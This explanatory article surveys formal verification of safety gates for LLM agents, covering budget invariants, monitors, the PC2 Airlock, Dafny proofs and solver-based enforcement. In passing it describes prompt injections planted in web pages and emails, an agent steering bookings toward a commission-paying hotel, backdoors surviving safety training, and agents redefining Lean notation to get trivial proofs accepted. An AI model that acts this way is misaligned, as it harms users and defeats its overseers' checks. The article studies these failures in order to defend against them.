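# Formally verified safety constraints for autonomous agents in digital and financial environments

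## What is a verified safety constraint on a software agent?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. Engineers have long applied it to processors, compilers and railway signalling, whose designs don't change during verification. Software agents are newer and harder to verify. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending messages, changing records or buying things, and carries them out through tools. A verified safety constraint on an agent is a precise statement of what must never happen, such as "never commit more than the budget", together with a proof that it never happens whatever the agent does, provided that certain assumptions about the surrounding system are true.

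The agent works in a loop. The model reads its goal and the material it has received so far, for example a price list and an email from a supplier. It then chooses a tool call, which is a single request to act on something outside the agent, such as a payment, a file change or a message. The tool runs, its result comes back as more text to read, and the loop repeats. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that the novelty is in where the behaviour comes from. An older automated trading system executes a strategy that analysts wrote beforehand and that an auditor can read. A language-model agent decides what to do as it runs, based on its goal, its memory and what it has just observed, so there is no text an auditor could read in advance to learn what it will do.

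### Instructions and training

The simplest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its instructions, but Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that written instructions cannot make an agent comply. The agent may add up wrongly. It may follow a command that a stranger planted in a web page it reads. Or it may serve someone else's interests, as in their running example, where a travel agency's agent tries to book a family into a hotel because the hotel pays the agency a commission. A person could approve every action, but then there is little point in delegating.

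Training makes an agent more likely to obey, and the size of that improvement matters a great deal in practice, but training gives a different kind of assurance from a proof. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) ranks guarantees by the situations they cover. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs somebody tested, a distributional one covers inputs of a specified kind, and a universal one covers every action the model can emit. According to the paper, training provides a distributional guarantee at most, and only when the assumptions behind that guarantee hold. It cites work in which models with deliberately planted bad behaviour kept that behaviour through standard safety training.

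*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark of 2,000 safety cases on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60 percent. Those agents used older models, and newer ones should do better, but a higher score still only measures how often an agent behaves safely. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding its budget on each order, independent of the others, the chance of at least one breach over 10,000 orders is about 63 percent. Breaches may also not be random, because an attacker can keep rewording an email until one version works.

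### A budget of 2,000 euros

For example, an agent might buy office supplies with a company card and a budget of 2,000 euros. When it places an order, the merchant puts a hold on the card to reserve the money. Some days later the merchant collects the money, and the hold becomes a settled charge. So far, settled charges total 1,500 euros and holds total another 400. The agent is now about to order a chair for 300 euros.

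Proving anything about this requires a domain model, which is a formal description of the states, the actions and their possible effects. A state is everything about the system at one moment that bears on the constraint. Two numbers are enough here, the total charged, c, and the total on hold, h. A step is any change from one state to the next. An order of amount a adds a to h, a settlement moves an amount from h to c, and a cancellation subtracts an amount from h. The agent requests orders, but merchants choose when to settle them. The safety constraint is that c never exceeds 2,000. This is a safety constraint because a finite record of events, in this case a card statement, can show a breach.

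The gate is a program between the agent and the card that checks each tool call before it runs and refuses any that fail. Suppose the gate adds the new order to the settled charges and compares the total with the budget. The total is 1,800, so the gate lets the order through.

| Event | Charged (c) | On hold (h) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 1,500 | 400 | 1,900 |
| Gate accepts the order of 300 | 1,500 | 700 | 2,200 |
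| The hold of 400 settles | 1,900 | 300 | 2,200 |
| The hold of 300 settles | 2,200 | 0 | 2,200 |

The gate's arithmetic was correct. The breach came with a settlement days after the gate's last decision, when there was no action left for the gate to block.

A gate that counts both charges (c) and holds (h) computes 1,500 + 400 + 300 = 2,200 and refuses the chair, though it would accept an order of up to 100 euros. We can prove by induction that c + h ≤ 2,000 is always true under this rule. The condition is true at the start, when both numbers are zero. The gate admits only orders that preserve it, a settlement leaves the sum unchanged, and a cancellation lowers it. The model has no other steps, so the condition remains true after any number of steps. Since h is never negative, c cannot exceed 2,000 either.

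An invariant is a condition that is true of every state the system can reach. An inductive invariant is a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. With the stricter gate in place, c ≤ 2,000 is an invariant but not an inductive one, so checking one step at a time cannot prove it. If c = 1,900 and h = 700, the condition is true, but one settlement can make it false. The system never reaches that state, but c ≤ 2,000 alone does not exclude it. The condition on the sum does, so the proof succeeds. Much of the work of verification is finding stronger conditions like this one. When an induction fails, either the system is unsafe or the condition was too weak, and the failure alone does not show which.

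Ciliberto and colleagues count the same way. Their travel contract caps total commitments at 2,000 euros, including fees, and treats the booking amount as the most the hotel can later charge. The proof needs this limit because if a merchant could settle for more than the hold, as happens when a restaurant adds a tip, the settlement would raise the sum and the induction would fail. The proof therefore assumes coverage, meaning that the domain model includes every effect that can occur.

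### Never and eventually

The budget rule forbids something, while other requirements demand that something eventually happen, such as a refund or a chair arriving. Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized this distinction in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of acceptable executions. A property P is a safety property if, for every execution outside P, there is some number i such that no continuation of its first i states lies in P. The budget rule meets this definition because once the charges have reached 2,200, no later event can change the fact that they passed 2,000. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation in P. The requirement that the chair eventually arrive is a liveness property, since the chair may still arrive however long it has been delayed.

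They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A demand like "buy the chair, and stay within budget until then" therefore splits into a safety part and a liveness part. Proving the safety part requires an invariance argument, like the induction on the card, while proving the liveness part requires a well-foundedness argument, which typically identifies a quantity that decreases as the system makes progress and cannot decrease forever.

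A program that monitors an agent step by step, and can intervene only by stopping it, can enforce only safety properties. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) established this for all mechanisms that monitor an execution and halt it when a violation is imminent. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on the steps taken so far. Because the execution might end at any moment, the monitor must reject an unacceptable beginning even if later steps could make the whole execution acceptable. It must also make any rejection after finitely many steps. Only safety properties meet both conditions. Schneider gives the example of a paid service. Once the customer has paid, a monitor can block the seller from doing anything except serve, but it cannot make the seller serve, because a seller who stops has taken no step for the monitor to block.

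A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property because a finite record can show a breach, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. The gate cannot block settlements either, so it has to refuse any order that would make them dangerous. Some secrecy requirements fall outside the scheme altogether, because whether a message leaks a secret depends partly on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different, and no single execution contains that information.

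Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only halt an agent. A monitor that can also take actions can do more. In PC2, a framework by Ciliberto and colleagues, a controller closes a contract before its deadline and refunds the client's deposit without waiting for the agent. However, safety alone is easy to satisfy, since an agent that never buys anything stays within its budget.

### What a "yes" means

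Four kinds of program do the checking in this field, and a favourable answer means something different from each.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a logical formula about numbers, strings or records can be true. To check that orders are harmless, one uses it to search for a counterexample: values of c, h and a for which the gate accepts the order and the sum afterwards exceeds 2,000. If the solver shows that no such values exist, then no accepted order leaves the sum above 2,000, whatever the values of c, h and a. This result applies only to the steps described in the formula, so it doesn't rule out violations through a kind of step that nobody wrote down. On hard formulas, the solver may also stop without an answer.

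A model checker, such as SPIN or NuSMV, searches all reachable states of a finite model for a violation. It would return a sequence of orders and settlements that breaks the limit for the gate that ignores holds, which is often more useful to an engineer than a proof. For the gate that counts holds, it would check every reachable pair of c and h, about two million in whole euros or 20 billion in cents, and find that none breaks the limit. That result is exhaustive for the model. A search that covers only chosen values or a fixed number of steps is a bounded check, and if it finds no violation, that result applies only within those bounds.

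A proof assistant, such as Lean, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. A person or an AI system can supply the proof, and nobody has to trust the supplier. Ciliberto and colleagues, who use Lean, specify that an accepted statement is shown to hold only under the axioms and interpretation of the chosen logic. Lean would certify the card argument for every possible budget at once, but it would not check whether the card described in the theorem works like a real one.

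A runtime monitor checks an agent's actions as it runs, and the gate is a monitor that checks each tool call before it executes. Its approval is the narrowest of all, establishing only that this step satisfies the rule given the state now on record. The chair received this kind of approval. Dantas and colleagues judge monitoring the most mature way to enforce constraints on agents, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. An inductive invariant can combine the separate approvals into a guarantee about the whole run, if someone has proved beforehand that every step the gate admits, and every step outside its control, preserves the invariant.

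### Origins

The idea of the gate goes back at least to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. To guard against legitimate users who write hostile programs, the report proposed a reference monitor, which validates every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough to analyze completely. Size alone counted against GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time that had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, including its supporting software. The report also said that every known team that had tried to break into such systems had succeeded, and that if a team ever failed, the system's security would still be unknown.

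By the mid-1970s, the requirement that the monitor run every time was called complete mediation. It applies during start-up, recovery and shutdown as well as normal operation. It means that an agent can affect the protected things only through the gate.

Another line of work replaced run-time checks with proofs checked before the program runs. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied this approach to operating systems, and *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) set out the general method. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety policy. The recipient checks the proof once and then runs the program without further checks. Finding the proof may be hard, but checking it is quick and mechanical, so the untrusted supplier does the harder work. One of Necula's examples is a short machine-code routine that adds up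 the integers in a list. Its proof relies on a loop invariant, a condition that is true when the loop begins and remains true after each pass. The condition c + h ≤ 2,000 plays the same role in the card example.

In proof-carrying code, the proof is about a finished program, but an agent's next action does not exist until the model produces it. PC2 therefore requires a new proof with every tool call. Moon and Varshney instead prove facts about the software between the model and its tools, and do not verify the model itself.

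### The form of the guarantee

Either way, the result is that the constraint holds for every action the agent may choose, provided the assumptions hold. For their main theorem, for example, Ciliberto and colleagues assume that the proof checker is sound, that the models of the tools cover every state that execution can reach, that the system's own control steps start the contract in a compliant state and keep it there, and that the software runs as specified. Under these assumptions, the constraint holds at every instant from the start of the contract to its close, for any sequence of requests and proposed proofs. The proof is again by induction, over operations.

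For the theorem to protect anyone, the recorded state must also stay accurate as the world changes (fidelity), and obeying the written constraint must give the protection people wanted (adequacy). The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. The trusted base that Moon and Varshney list includes the written policy, the correspondence between modelled events and real effects, the verification software with its compiler, and a small piece of code that passes the model's choices along. It does not include the model, its prompts or its training.

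## How can a proof cover an agent whose actions cannot be predicted?

A proof can leave the model out of the trusted base because it only has to show that the software around the model maintains the constraint whatever the model outputs. That is a claim about ordinary code, and proving it doesn't require predicting the model. The earlier induction on the office-supplies card had this form, since it covered orders of any amount and did not depend on the agent's reasons for placing them.

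Verification languages have a standard device for handling unpredictable values, called havoc. It gives a variable an arbitrary value, and the verifier accepts a claim about the program only if the claim is true for every value the variable could have received. Moon and Varshney apply havoc to the model. They work in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs about a program before it runs, and they declare the model as a procedure with no body that returns a value of type Action. An Action is one of a fixed list of operations that the software offers, together with its arguments, such as "read this file". Because the procedure has no code to analyze, the verifier has to allow for every possible Action.

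The proof covers long schemes as well as single bad outputs, because any strategy, however far ahead the model plans, results in some sequence of actions, and the proof holds for every sequence. An instruction planted in an email can change which sequence occurs, but the proof covers the new sequence too. It also covers randomized strategies, because every outcome of the random draws results in a sequence of actions.

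Other projects make the same assumption. *PerMIT* (2026), which proves theorems in Lean about the long-term memory of agents, models the protected language model as an arbitrary function and lets an attacker choose every tool output and all pasted text. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats the model as an adversary, and calls this the strongest position available to a method that does not depend on the model's internals. It also mentions the alternative of assuming a probability distribution over the model's outputs and proving something about the expected case. Such a result would hold only if the outputs followed that distribution.

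Havoc treats the model as arbitrary, so a gate designed on that assumption cannot take good training into account. The gate has to reject an order that could break the budget even if this particular model would reliably have cancelled an earlier order in time. Havoc also cannot show that the agent will ever accomplish anything, since one of the possible models does nothing. Nor does it help with lies or manipulation, which depend on what a message means.

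### Proving the gate once

Moon and Varshney describe the software between the model and its tools as a transition system with five parts: a set of states, the set of actions the model can emit, a set of boundary events (effects on the outside world, such as payments), a starting state and a step relation. The step relation lists the possible steps, each of the form "in state s, on action a, the software produces event e and moves to state s′". Every state must have at least one step for every action. When the software refuses an action, it takes a step whose event has no effect. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) marks each step as allowed or forbidden. Because the policy applies to the event, it limits what the software does as well as what it records.

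They use two such systems. The abstract model, M, contains only what matters for safety, so it is comparatively easy to prove that M obeys its policy on every sequence of actions. The implementation, I, has the program's working details. To carry safety over from M to I, they need a relation R between the states of the two systems and a relation Q between their events, which together meet three conditions:

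- Initial condition: R relates the two starting states.
- Step condition: if R relates the current states and I takes a step on action a, then M has a step on the same action a, Q relates the two events, and R relates the two new states.
- Safety preservation: if M's step obeys M's policy, then I's matching step obeys I's policy.

The soundness theorem is that if M obeys its policy on every sequence of actions, and the three conditions are true, then every step of I obeys I's policy, whatever supplies the actions. The proof is by induction and assumes nothing about where the actions come from. In any run of I, the two systems start in related states, so the step condition gives a step of M that matches I's first step. The new states are again related, so the second step also has a match, and so on. This builds a run of M on exactly the actions that I received. M obeys its policy on every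 sequence of actions, including this one, so by safety preservation each step of I obeys I's policy.

For the card, the implementation might keep a list of orders with merchants, dates and amounts, while the abstract model keeps only the total committed. R relates a list to a number when the amounts on the list add up to that number. If a bug caused the program to fail to record an order whenever a merchant's server was slow to reply, an order of 300 euros could be an event that leaves the list unchanged. M has no step in which that event leaves the total unchanged, so the step condition would fail and Dafny would reject the proof.

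The theorem protects the real card only if every real effect appears as one of the modelled events. This requires complete mediation and an accurate event model.

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building agents. A PocketFlow agent is a graph, and the software moves from node to node along the edge whose label matches the model's latest action. The verified version has four types of action and enforces three properties: the agent may read files only inside its workspace folder, it may call only tools on an approved list, and it must stop after a set number of steps. As with the card, the induction needed conditions beyond the properties themselves, for example that the length of the recorded history agrees with the step counter.

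An automated pipeline built on the language models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 read the agent's code, wrote the specifications and proofs in Dafny, and repaired them when the verifier rejected them. The researchers ran it four times, on a file-reading agent and on an agent that looks up documents before answering. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph. Each pipeline run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, a modest amount for something a developer does once, before deployment. Dafny then compiles the verified code to Python. When the researchers gave the compiled program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

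PocketFlow is tiny, though, and nobody has yet shown that the method scales to a framework with dozens of action types. The form of the actions matters even more than their number. If one of the actions is "run this shell command", then under havoc the command can be anything, and a rule that allows the action in effect allows everything a shell can do. Moon and Varshney acknowledge this and argue that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow an interface the developers choose.

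David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, prove a gate correct for a language of constraints. Their agents look for security holes in a client's systems, where an attack that is welcome against one server is harmful against another. An operator writes a contract that lists the permitted targets, the allowed and forbidden kinds of effect, the budgets, and the places where findings may go. In their example, the agent may test subdomains of example.com with two read-only types of web request, at most 10,000 times, and may report only to the operator's dashboard. If a page redirects the agent to a host outside that domain, the gate refuses the next request. If a hidden instruction on a page prompts the agent to send its findings to an attacker's site, the gate refuses that request too. A program can always decide these checks. The theorem, verified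 in Lean, covers every contract in the language and every behaviour of the agent, so a new contract needs no new proof.

David and colleagues define a run as satisfying the contract when every event in it passes the checks, given the events before it. The gate tests exactly this condition, so the theorem proves that the gate enforces the contract, but not that the contract prevents the harm. For example, a contract that counted only settled charges could meet the theorem's conditions and still let the agent overspend on the chair.

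Some agents write and run their own code, so any fixed list of actions seems too small. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) instead verify the interpreter, the program that executes the agent's code. Their constraint applies to the flow of information. Every value carries a label such as "secret" or "untrusted", and every operation passes the labels on to its results. They prove a form of noninterference, which roughly means that secret inputs do not affect public outputs. This is one of the secrecy requirements that a monitor of single runs cannot enforce.

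Garby and colleagues show how easily an unproved tracker can miss a leak. In CaMeL, an earlier defence, a program can begin with a variable called "rich" set to true and change it to false only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment, and the tracker, which follows only executed steps, never marks the variable as secret. The program can then test "rich" and send an email that reveals the balance is high. Garby and colleagues prove their theorem for every program in their language, including programs that the model writes during the run.

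### Demanding a proof for each action

All these designs fix in advance which actions the gate will accept. In PC2, Ciliberto and colleagues have the parties write down only the constraint that must stay true and models of what the tools can do. Each tool call must come with a proof that it keeps the constraint, and the gate, called the Airlock, runs the call only if the proof is correct.

A PC2 contract has six components: a space of states, a constraint C on those states, a view that gives the part of the state the agent can see, a list of tools, a control routine that only the Airlock can run, and a test for whether the contract is still active. Each tool consists of a program and a model D of what running it may lead to. D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting in state s, may pass through state s′. These states include those in the middle of a call, after a failure, and after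 a change the agent did not cause, such as a hotel cancelling a room. Coverage requires the model to include every state that can occur, though it may also include states that never do.

Suppose the agent has seen view v and requests a call with input i. The Airlock derives this statement, and the agent must supply a proof of it:

> For every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s) true, at least one s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and C(s′) is true for every such s′.

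Several real situations may look the same to the agent, so the call has to be safe in all of them. The proof may assume that C is true beforehand, because the earlier steps preserved it. The phrase "at least one" is needed because if the model listed no outcomes for some call, "every outcome is compliant" would be trivially true, and the Airlock would run a call whose effects the model does not describe.

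The Airlock forms the statement itself because an agent that supplied both the statement and the proof could prove something irrelevant. Even a statement that looks correct is risky, since a redefined symbol can turn it into "True", which anyone can prove. Ciliberto and colleagues cite agents that exploited notation changes this way in a system for submitting Lean proofs. The Airlock can avoid this by building the statement directly in the internal language of Lean's checker, where the agent's notation has no effect.

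The world can change while a proof is being found, so a request specifies the view it relies on and the number of control steps, n, for which it should remain valid. The proof must cover every state that could be reached within n control steps. If the Airlock has taken more than n steps by the time it has checked the proof, it does not run the call. An accepted proof authorizes a single call, so the agent cannot book the same room twice with one proof.

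#### The travel contract

In the running example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The constraint has three clauses: committed spending, including fees, is at most 2,000 euros; no one except the consulate has received the passport; and every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The rating stands in for a judgement that no formula captures. When they sign, the parties choose a model and a prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews, and they agree to treat the recorded rating as final.

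The agency's agent first tries to book the Belvedere, a hotel that pays the agency a commission, for 260 euros. The price is well within the budget, but in one possible outcome the records show a booking at the Belvedere, which has no rating, so this outcome breaks the constraint. The statement the agent would have to prove is therefore false, and a sound checker accepts no proof of it. The agent then requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again to try for a better one and gets the recorded 5.

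Next it tries the Aurora, which receives an 8, and asks to book the first night for 900 euros. In a simple model of the booking tool, the call either fails and leaves the records unchanged, or adds the booking and commits up to 900 euros. In both cases, spending stays within the budget, the passport has not moved, and the only hotel on record is rated 8. The agent cannot see the passport's contents, so its proof has to work for any contents, which is easy because the constraint doesn't mention them. Lean's automated tools can handle this kind of arithmetic and case-checking. The Airlock accepts the proof and makes the booking.

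Later, someone posing as the visa office emails to ask that the passport be sent to a new address. The agent believes the email and requests the call, but the Airlock refuses because the address is not on the approved list. The Airlock cannot recognize either the commission or the fraud, but its check does not depend on recognizing them.

The same gate controls payment. The Airlock holds 300 euros for the agency, and the precondition for the tool that releases the money is the contract's goal, a booking for each night and a granted visa. While the visa is pending, the agent cannot prove the goal, so its claim fails. Once the consulate has granted the visa, the agent can prove the goal and the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family, so the family cannot withhold money the agency has earned.

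#### Compliance at every instant

The theorem guarantees compliance at every instant, including the middle of a call, because D lists the intermediate states as well as the final one. In the induction, the checker has accepted a proof for each tool call, and that proof covers the actual starting state, so every state the call can reach is compliant. For control steps, an earlier proof has shown that control preserves C.

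The theorem also assumes that the checker is sound. Requiring several independent checkers to agree can reduce the risk that this assumption fails, because only one of them then has to be sound.

When the contract is signed, nobody has observed the state of the system, and C may be too complex for any program to test. The contract therefore starts inactive. The control routine checks for simple signs of readiness, such as the 300 euros being in the Airlock's custody, and activates the contract only through a procedure that provably ends in a compliant state.

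Once the contract is active, control has to keep C true while the agent is thinking, and some constraints make this impossible. For example, an agent might run cloud computing jobs that cost 2 euros a minute and take 5 minutes to shut down, on a budget of 100 euros. The constraint "the bill is at most 100 euros" is still true when the bill is 99, but no action can keep it true, because shutting down adds another 10 euros. Ciliberto and colleagues use a stronger constraint for this case, in which the bill plus the cost of a shutdown must fit the budget, just as holds are counted on the card. At a bill of 80 euros, the sum is 80 + 10 = 90. Control can wait 5 more minutes, until the bill is 90 euros and the sum is 100, and then it must start stopping the jobs.

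The framework assumes that the Airlock's execution loop runs operations one after another without gaps, takes a fresh reading after each, and executes exactly the tool and input covered by the proof. If another program could swap the input after the check, even a perfect checker would offer no protection. Real software always has small gaps between operations. If these gaps have a known maximum length, the framework can account for them by adding to each tool's model whatever might change in that time.

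*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a similar gate for financial agents. An AI system translates an institution's policies into Lean, and an action runs only if Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, verifies that it satisfies those policies. Ciliberto and colleagues object that the proposal has no argument connecting an accepted action to all the states that may follow it. A proof that an order complies with the rules when the agent places it would not establish what happens when the order executes.

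### Letting a solver decide

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also checks every action against a formal constraint, but the reasoning happens inside the gate. The agent submits its action in a strict format, and a fixed parser turns it into a logical formula. Z3, a widely used SMT solver, then tests this formula together with the current state and the safety rules. The agent can also send a proof, but the gate does not rely on it, because the proof might describe a different action from the one that would run.

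In Wu and colleagues' main example, an agent may transfer at most 500 a day, and only someone with privilege level 10 may change the limit. The agent has level 1. If it splits a forbidden payment into three transfers of 200, the gate allows two and refuses the third, which would bring the total to 600. The gate also refuses to let the agent raise the limit. In tests with five language models, the gate made the right decision every time in this scenario, with an average solving time of 0.44 milliseconds. A conventional access check that considered each transfer separately was right only half the time with four of the five models. Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations of the mechanism, and the scenario is so small that the tests are little more than that.

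Their gate applies a weaker test than PC2, and this matters more than the speed. It runs an action if the combined formula is satisfiable, meaning that at least one next state fits both the action and the rules. PC2 requires every possible next state to comply. The two tests agree when an action has exactly one possible outcome, as Wu and colleagues assume. Suppose, however, that the agent has committed 1,950 euros of its 2,000 and wants to pay a restaurant 50 euros, but the restaurant may add a tip. If the formula leaves the tip open, the solver can set it to zero and approve a payment that may break the budget. The safe procedure is to have the solver look for an outcome that breaks the rules and to run the action only if there is none. The gate's test may be good enough for transfers between accounts in a single ledger, but not when the other party is a merchant, hotel or market.

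### Who does the work, and what a refusal means

| Approach | Who reasons, and when | Constraints it can express | What a refusal means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney | Developers or their AI tools, once before deployment | Rules that the verified code can evaluate | The action breaks the rule |
| David and colleagues | The designers, once for the whole contract language | Targets, kinds of effect, budgets, declared disclosures | The action breaks the contract |
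| Wu and colleagues | A solver, at each action | Formulas the solver can decide, about actions with one outcome | The modelled next state would break the rules |
| Ciliberto and colleagues | The agent or a helper, before each call | Any precise statement about the state | No valid proof arrived in time |

Ciliberto and colleagues argue that their approach permits more. They prove that the statement the Airlock derives is the most permissive safe test. Given the same tool models and the same view, any rule that never admits an unsafe call admits only calls for which the statement is true. For some contracts, no program can decide which statements are true, so every safe fixed rule must refuse some harmless calls. Their example is a rule for the travel budget that caps each of the three nights at 600 euros. The rule is safe, but it rejects a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500,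 although the total is only 1,900.

That example flatters PC2, I'd say unfairly if the paper stopped there, because a better rule is easy to write.

A gate that adds up commitments and compares the sum with 2,000, like the one on the office card, admits all three bookings. Ciliberto and colleagues concede that where a program can decide the statement, a fixed rule can enforce exactly the same constraint once someone has derived it. The booking and passport clauses of the travel contract need only sums and lookups, so the two routes can admit the same calls for constraints of this kind.

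Letting the agent supply a proof helps with constraints that no fixed program can decide. For example, a contract might let the agent run a program only if that program never deletes anything outside its own folder. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, but the agent can write a particular program in a simple style and prove that it meets this condition, much as in proof-carrying code.

A fixed-rule gate takes a lot of work to set up and little afterwards, until someone changes the rule or the software and has to repeat the proof. PC2 spreads the effort over the calls. The parties still need sound tool models and a control routine with its own proof, but they do not have to design a permission rule and prove it safe. The two approaches also work well together. If someone has already proved a rule safe, the agent can prove any call the rule admits by evaluating the rule and applying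 the theorem. It needs new reasoning only for calls outside the rule.

An agent can find that fresh proof by trial and error. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes this process for ordinary programs. A coding agent writes a proof, and the proof assistant Coq checks it. If Coq rejects the proof, the surrounding software sends the failing step and the error message back to the agent, which tries again until Coq accepts a version or it runs out of retries. An agent under PC2 could work the same way, but it would have a deadline because its information about the world becomes outdated.

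A refusal under PC2 is therefore hard to interpret. The statement may be false, it may be true but too hard for the agent to prove, or the proof may have arrived too late. Even if the statement is false, the call might not have done damage, because the tool model may include outcomes that never happen. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which concerns checkers for untrusted solvers' answers, likewise allows a checker to reject a correct certificate, because this loses a usable result but never lets a wrong one through.

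A lost result is usually a nuisance for an agent that books hotels, but it is more serious when doing nothing is dangerous, for example when an agent needs to close a losing position and cannot find the proof in time. PC2's control routine can act without the agent, but only in ways that somebody programmed and proved safe beforehand. Nobody knows how often this would matter, because Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how reliably agents find proofs or what resources the proofs require. They want any evaluation of this to report completed tasks and rejected calls alongside violations, so that a gate cannot score well by rejecting everything.

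## How are constraints enforced while an agent works, and at what cost?

Several groups have measured both violations and completed tasks for gates that apply fixed rules. Most of them used τ-bench or its successor τ²-bench, which simulate customer service at a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, the agent changes a database through tools, and a written policy sets out what the agent may do. A task succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. One of the shop's policies is roughly that the agent may give a refund only after identifying the customer, and only to the original payment method.

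### From a sentence to a verdict

Enforcing this sentence takes some decisions that the sentence leaves open, beginning with what counts as identification. Suppose the agent has a tool identify(email), which returns a customer number or an error, and a tool refund(o, p), which repays order o to payment method p. The shop's database holds owner(o), the customer who placed the order, and paid(o), the method that paid for it. In temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, the policy becomes:

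> G [ refund(o, p) → ( O identified(owner(o)) ∧ p = paid(o) ) ]

G means "at every step", O means "at some step so far", the arrow means "implies" and ∧ means "and". The event identified(u) happens when a lookup returns customer u. So whenever the agent refunds an order, a lookup must already have returned the order's owner, and the money must go to the original payment method. Writing owner(o) prevents the agent from identifying one customer and refunding someone else's order, which the English sentence, read literally, would allow.

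SMT solvers have no built-in operators for time, so the next step is to number the calls. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, give a translation of this kind for their system, Agent-C. G turns into "for every step t" and O into "for some earlier step s":

> For every t, o and p: if call t is refund(o, p), then p = paid(o), and there is an s < t such that call s is a lookup that returned owner(o).

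One of their test cases supplies the facts. A customer called Mia Garcia paid for an order by credit card and wants the refund on her PayPal account instead. Suppose a lookup of her email address has already returned her customer number, and the agent proposes a refund to the card. The gate gives the solver the rule, together with what it has on record:

- call 1 = identify, and its result = Mia
- call 2 = refund(order, card)
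- owner(order) = Mia, and paid(order) = card

The solver checks whether all of this can be true at once. Call 2 is the only refund, so the rule requires a lookup before step 2 that returned Mia, and call 1 meets this requirement. The rule also requires card = card, which is true, so the solver returns "satisfiable" and the gate runs the call. If the agent proposes PayPal instead, the rule requires PayPal = card, which is false whatever the other values are. The solver then returns "unsatisfiable" and the gate blocks the call.

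| Record so far | Proposed refund | What the rule needs | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup returned Mia | To the card | Mia = Mia, card = card | Satisfiable: run |
| Lookup returned Mia | To PayPal | PayPal = card | Unsatisfiable: refuse |
| Lookup returned Tom | To the card | Tom = Mia | Unsatisfiable: refuse |
| No lookup | To the card | A step before step 1 | Unsatisfiable: refuse |

Running a call because a formula is satisfiable is risky when some values are unknown, as the restaurant tip showed. If the gate never looked up paid(order), the solver could set it to PayPal and approve the refund that the policy forbids. Agent-C avoids this by reading such values from the tools' records, through functions the tool developers provide. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes those records in the meantime.

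Agent-C counts a record as compliant if at least one continuation of it satisfies the policy. This test is right for the refund rule, because nothing that happens later can repair a wrong refund. Under a rule such as "after every refund, send a receipt", the record stays compliant as long as the agent could still send the receipt, but the gate cannot make the agent send it. If the agent tries to finish without sending it, Agent-C ends the run with an error. The theorem that a finished run satisfies the whole policy covers only runs that end without this error.

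### How the systems differ

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, offer the lightest version, which involves no proofs. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In their example, a bank transfer triggers a check of whether the recipient is outside the family, and if so, the user must confirm the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider. The check is an ordinary Python function, so a rule is only as reliable as that function. For instance, to catch code that prints material from untrusted websites, their function searches the source code for addresses missing from an approved list, but they concede that tracking the data itself would be more accurate.

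For the refund policy, one AgentSpec rule could stop any refund that doesn't go to the original payment method. If the developer mistakenly wrote the rule to check against the customer's default card, nothing in AgentSpec would reveal the mistake before someone tested for it.

*VeriGuard* describes a system that would catch such a mistake in advance. The system generates a policy as code and verifies it against a safety specification, revising the code until the proof succeeds. While the agent works, a lightweight monitor checks each proposed action against the verified policy. For the refund policy, the proof would have to show that, for every possible record, the code returns "allow" only if an earlier lookup returned the owner and the payment methods match. The comparison with the default card would make that proof fail.

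Agent-C intervenes earlier in the run than either, while the model is still writing the call. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, drawing each one from a list of candidates with probabilities. Agent-C has the model write the tool's name and then each argument, and checks each argument's type. Once the call is complete, the Z3 solver tests it against the record. If the call fails, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name and has the model write a different call, with a penalty on the rejected choice. Providers of closed models do not expose all the probabilities, so with those models Agent-C has to request a whole new call. After a set number of failures, Agent-C stops retrying and adds an error message to the conversation that lists possible reasons.

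Kamath and colleagues found that, with the small open model Qwen3-8B, backtracking instead of starting over cut the text the model had to read by 24 percent on shop tasks and 40 percent on airline tasks. It also raised success on the shop tasks from 36.5 to 42.1 percent, and the model broke no rules with either method.

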